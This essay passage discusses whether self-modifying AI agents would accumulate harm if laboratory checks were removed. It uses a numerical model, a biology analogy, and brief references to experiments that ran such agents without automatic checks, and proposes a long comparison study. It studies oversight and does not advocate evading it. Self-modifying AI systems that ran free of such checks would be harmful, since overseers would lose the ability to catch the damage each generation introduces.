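Fast progress at a company does not show what would happen to a lineage of AI systems working alone, because the company's checks remove an unknown amount of harm. Suppose each generation of changes at one laboratory adds 20 points of improvement and 30 points of harm, and its staff and tests catch nine-tenths of the harm. The laboratory gains 17 points per generation. A second laboratory, whose changes add 20 points of improvement and only 3 of harm, gains the same 17 points without any checks. The two look the same from outside, but the first would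 lose 10 points per generation if it stopped checking.

Biologists have the same difficulty with wild populations. They can tell little from steady fitness about how many harmful mutations arise, so they weaken selection to find out. A few experiments on self-modifying agents have done something similar. Without its automatic checks, ELITE ended no better than it started, and the Darwin Gödel Machine made little progress without its archive. Both experiments were short, though, and neither cut the agents off from every outside check.

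The evidence from the companies also covers a short time. METR compared progress since October 2025 with the period before it, and a year allows only a few generations of models. If each generation lost 1 per cent of some ability that no benchmark measures, the total loss after five generations would be about 5 per cent and might go unnoticed. Much of METR's evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, where automatic checks work best.

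*Self-Evolving Coding Agents* distinguishes between keeping a change and showing that it helps later. Passing a test shows that the code works under particular conditions, but proving that the agent has improved requires a benefit on new tasks that reuse the change. The survey calls for better evidence of gains and losses over time, especially when agents change their own models. One way to get this evidence would be to run two versions of the same self-modifying agent for many generations, one with tests and stored copies and one without, and regularly compare them on tasks neither had seen.
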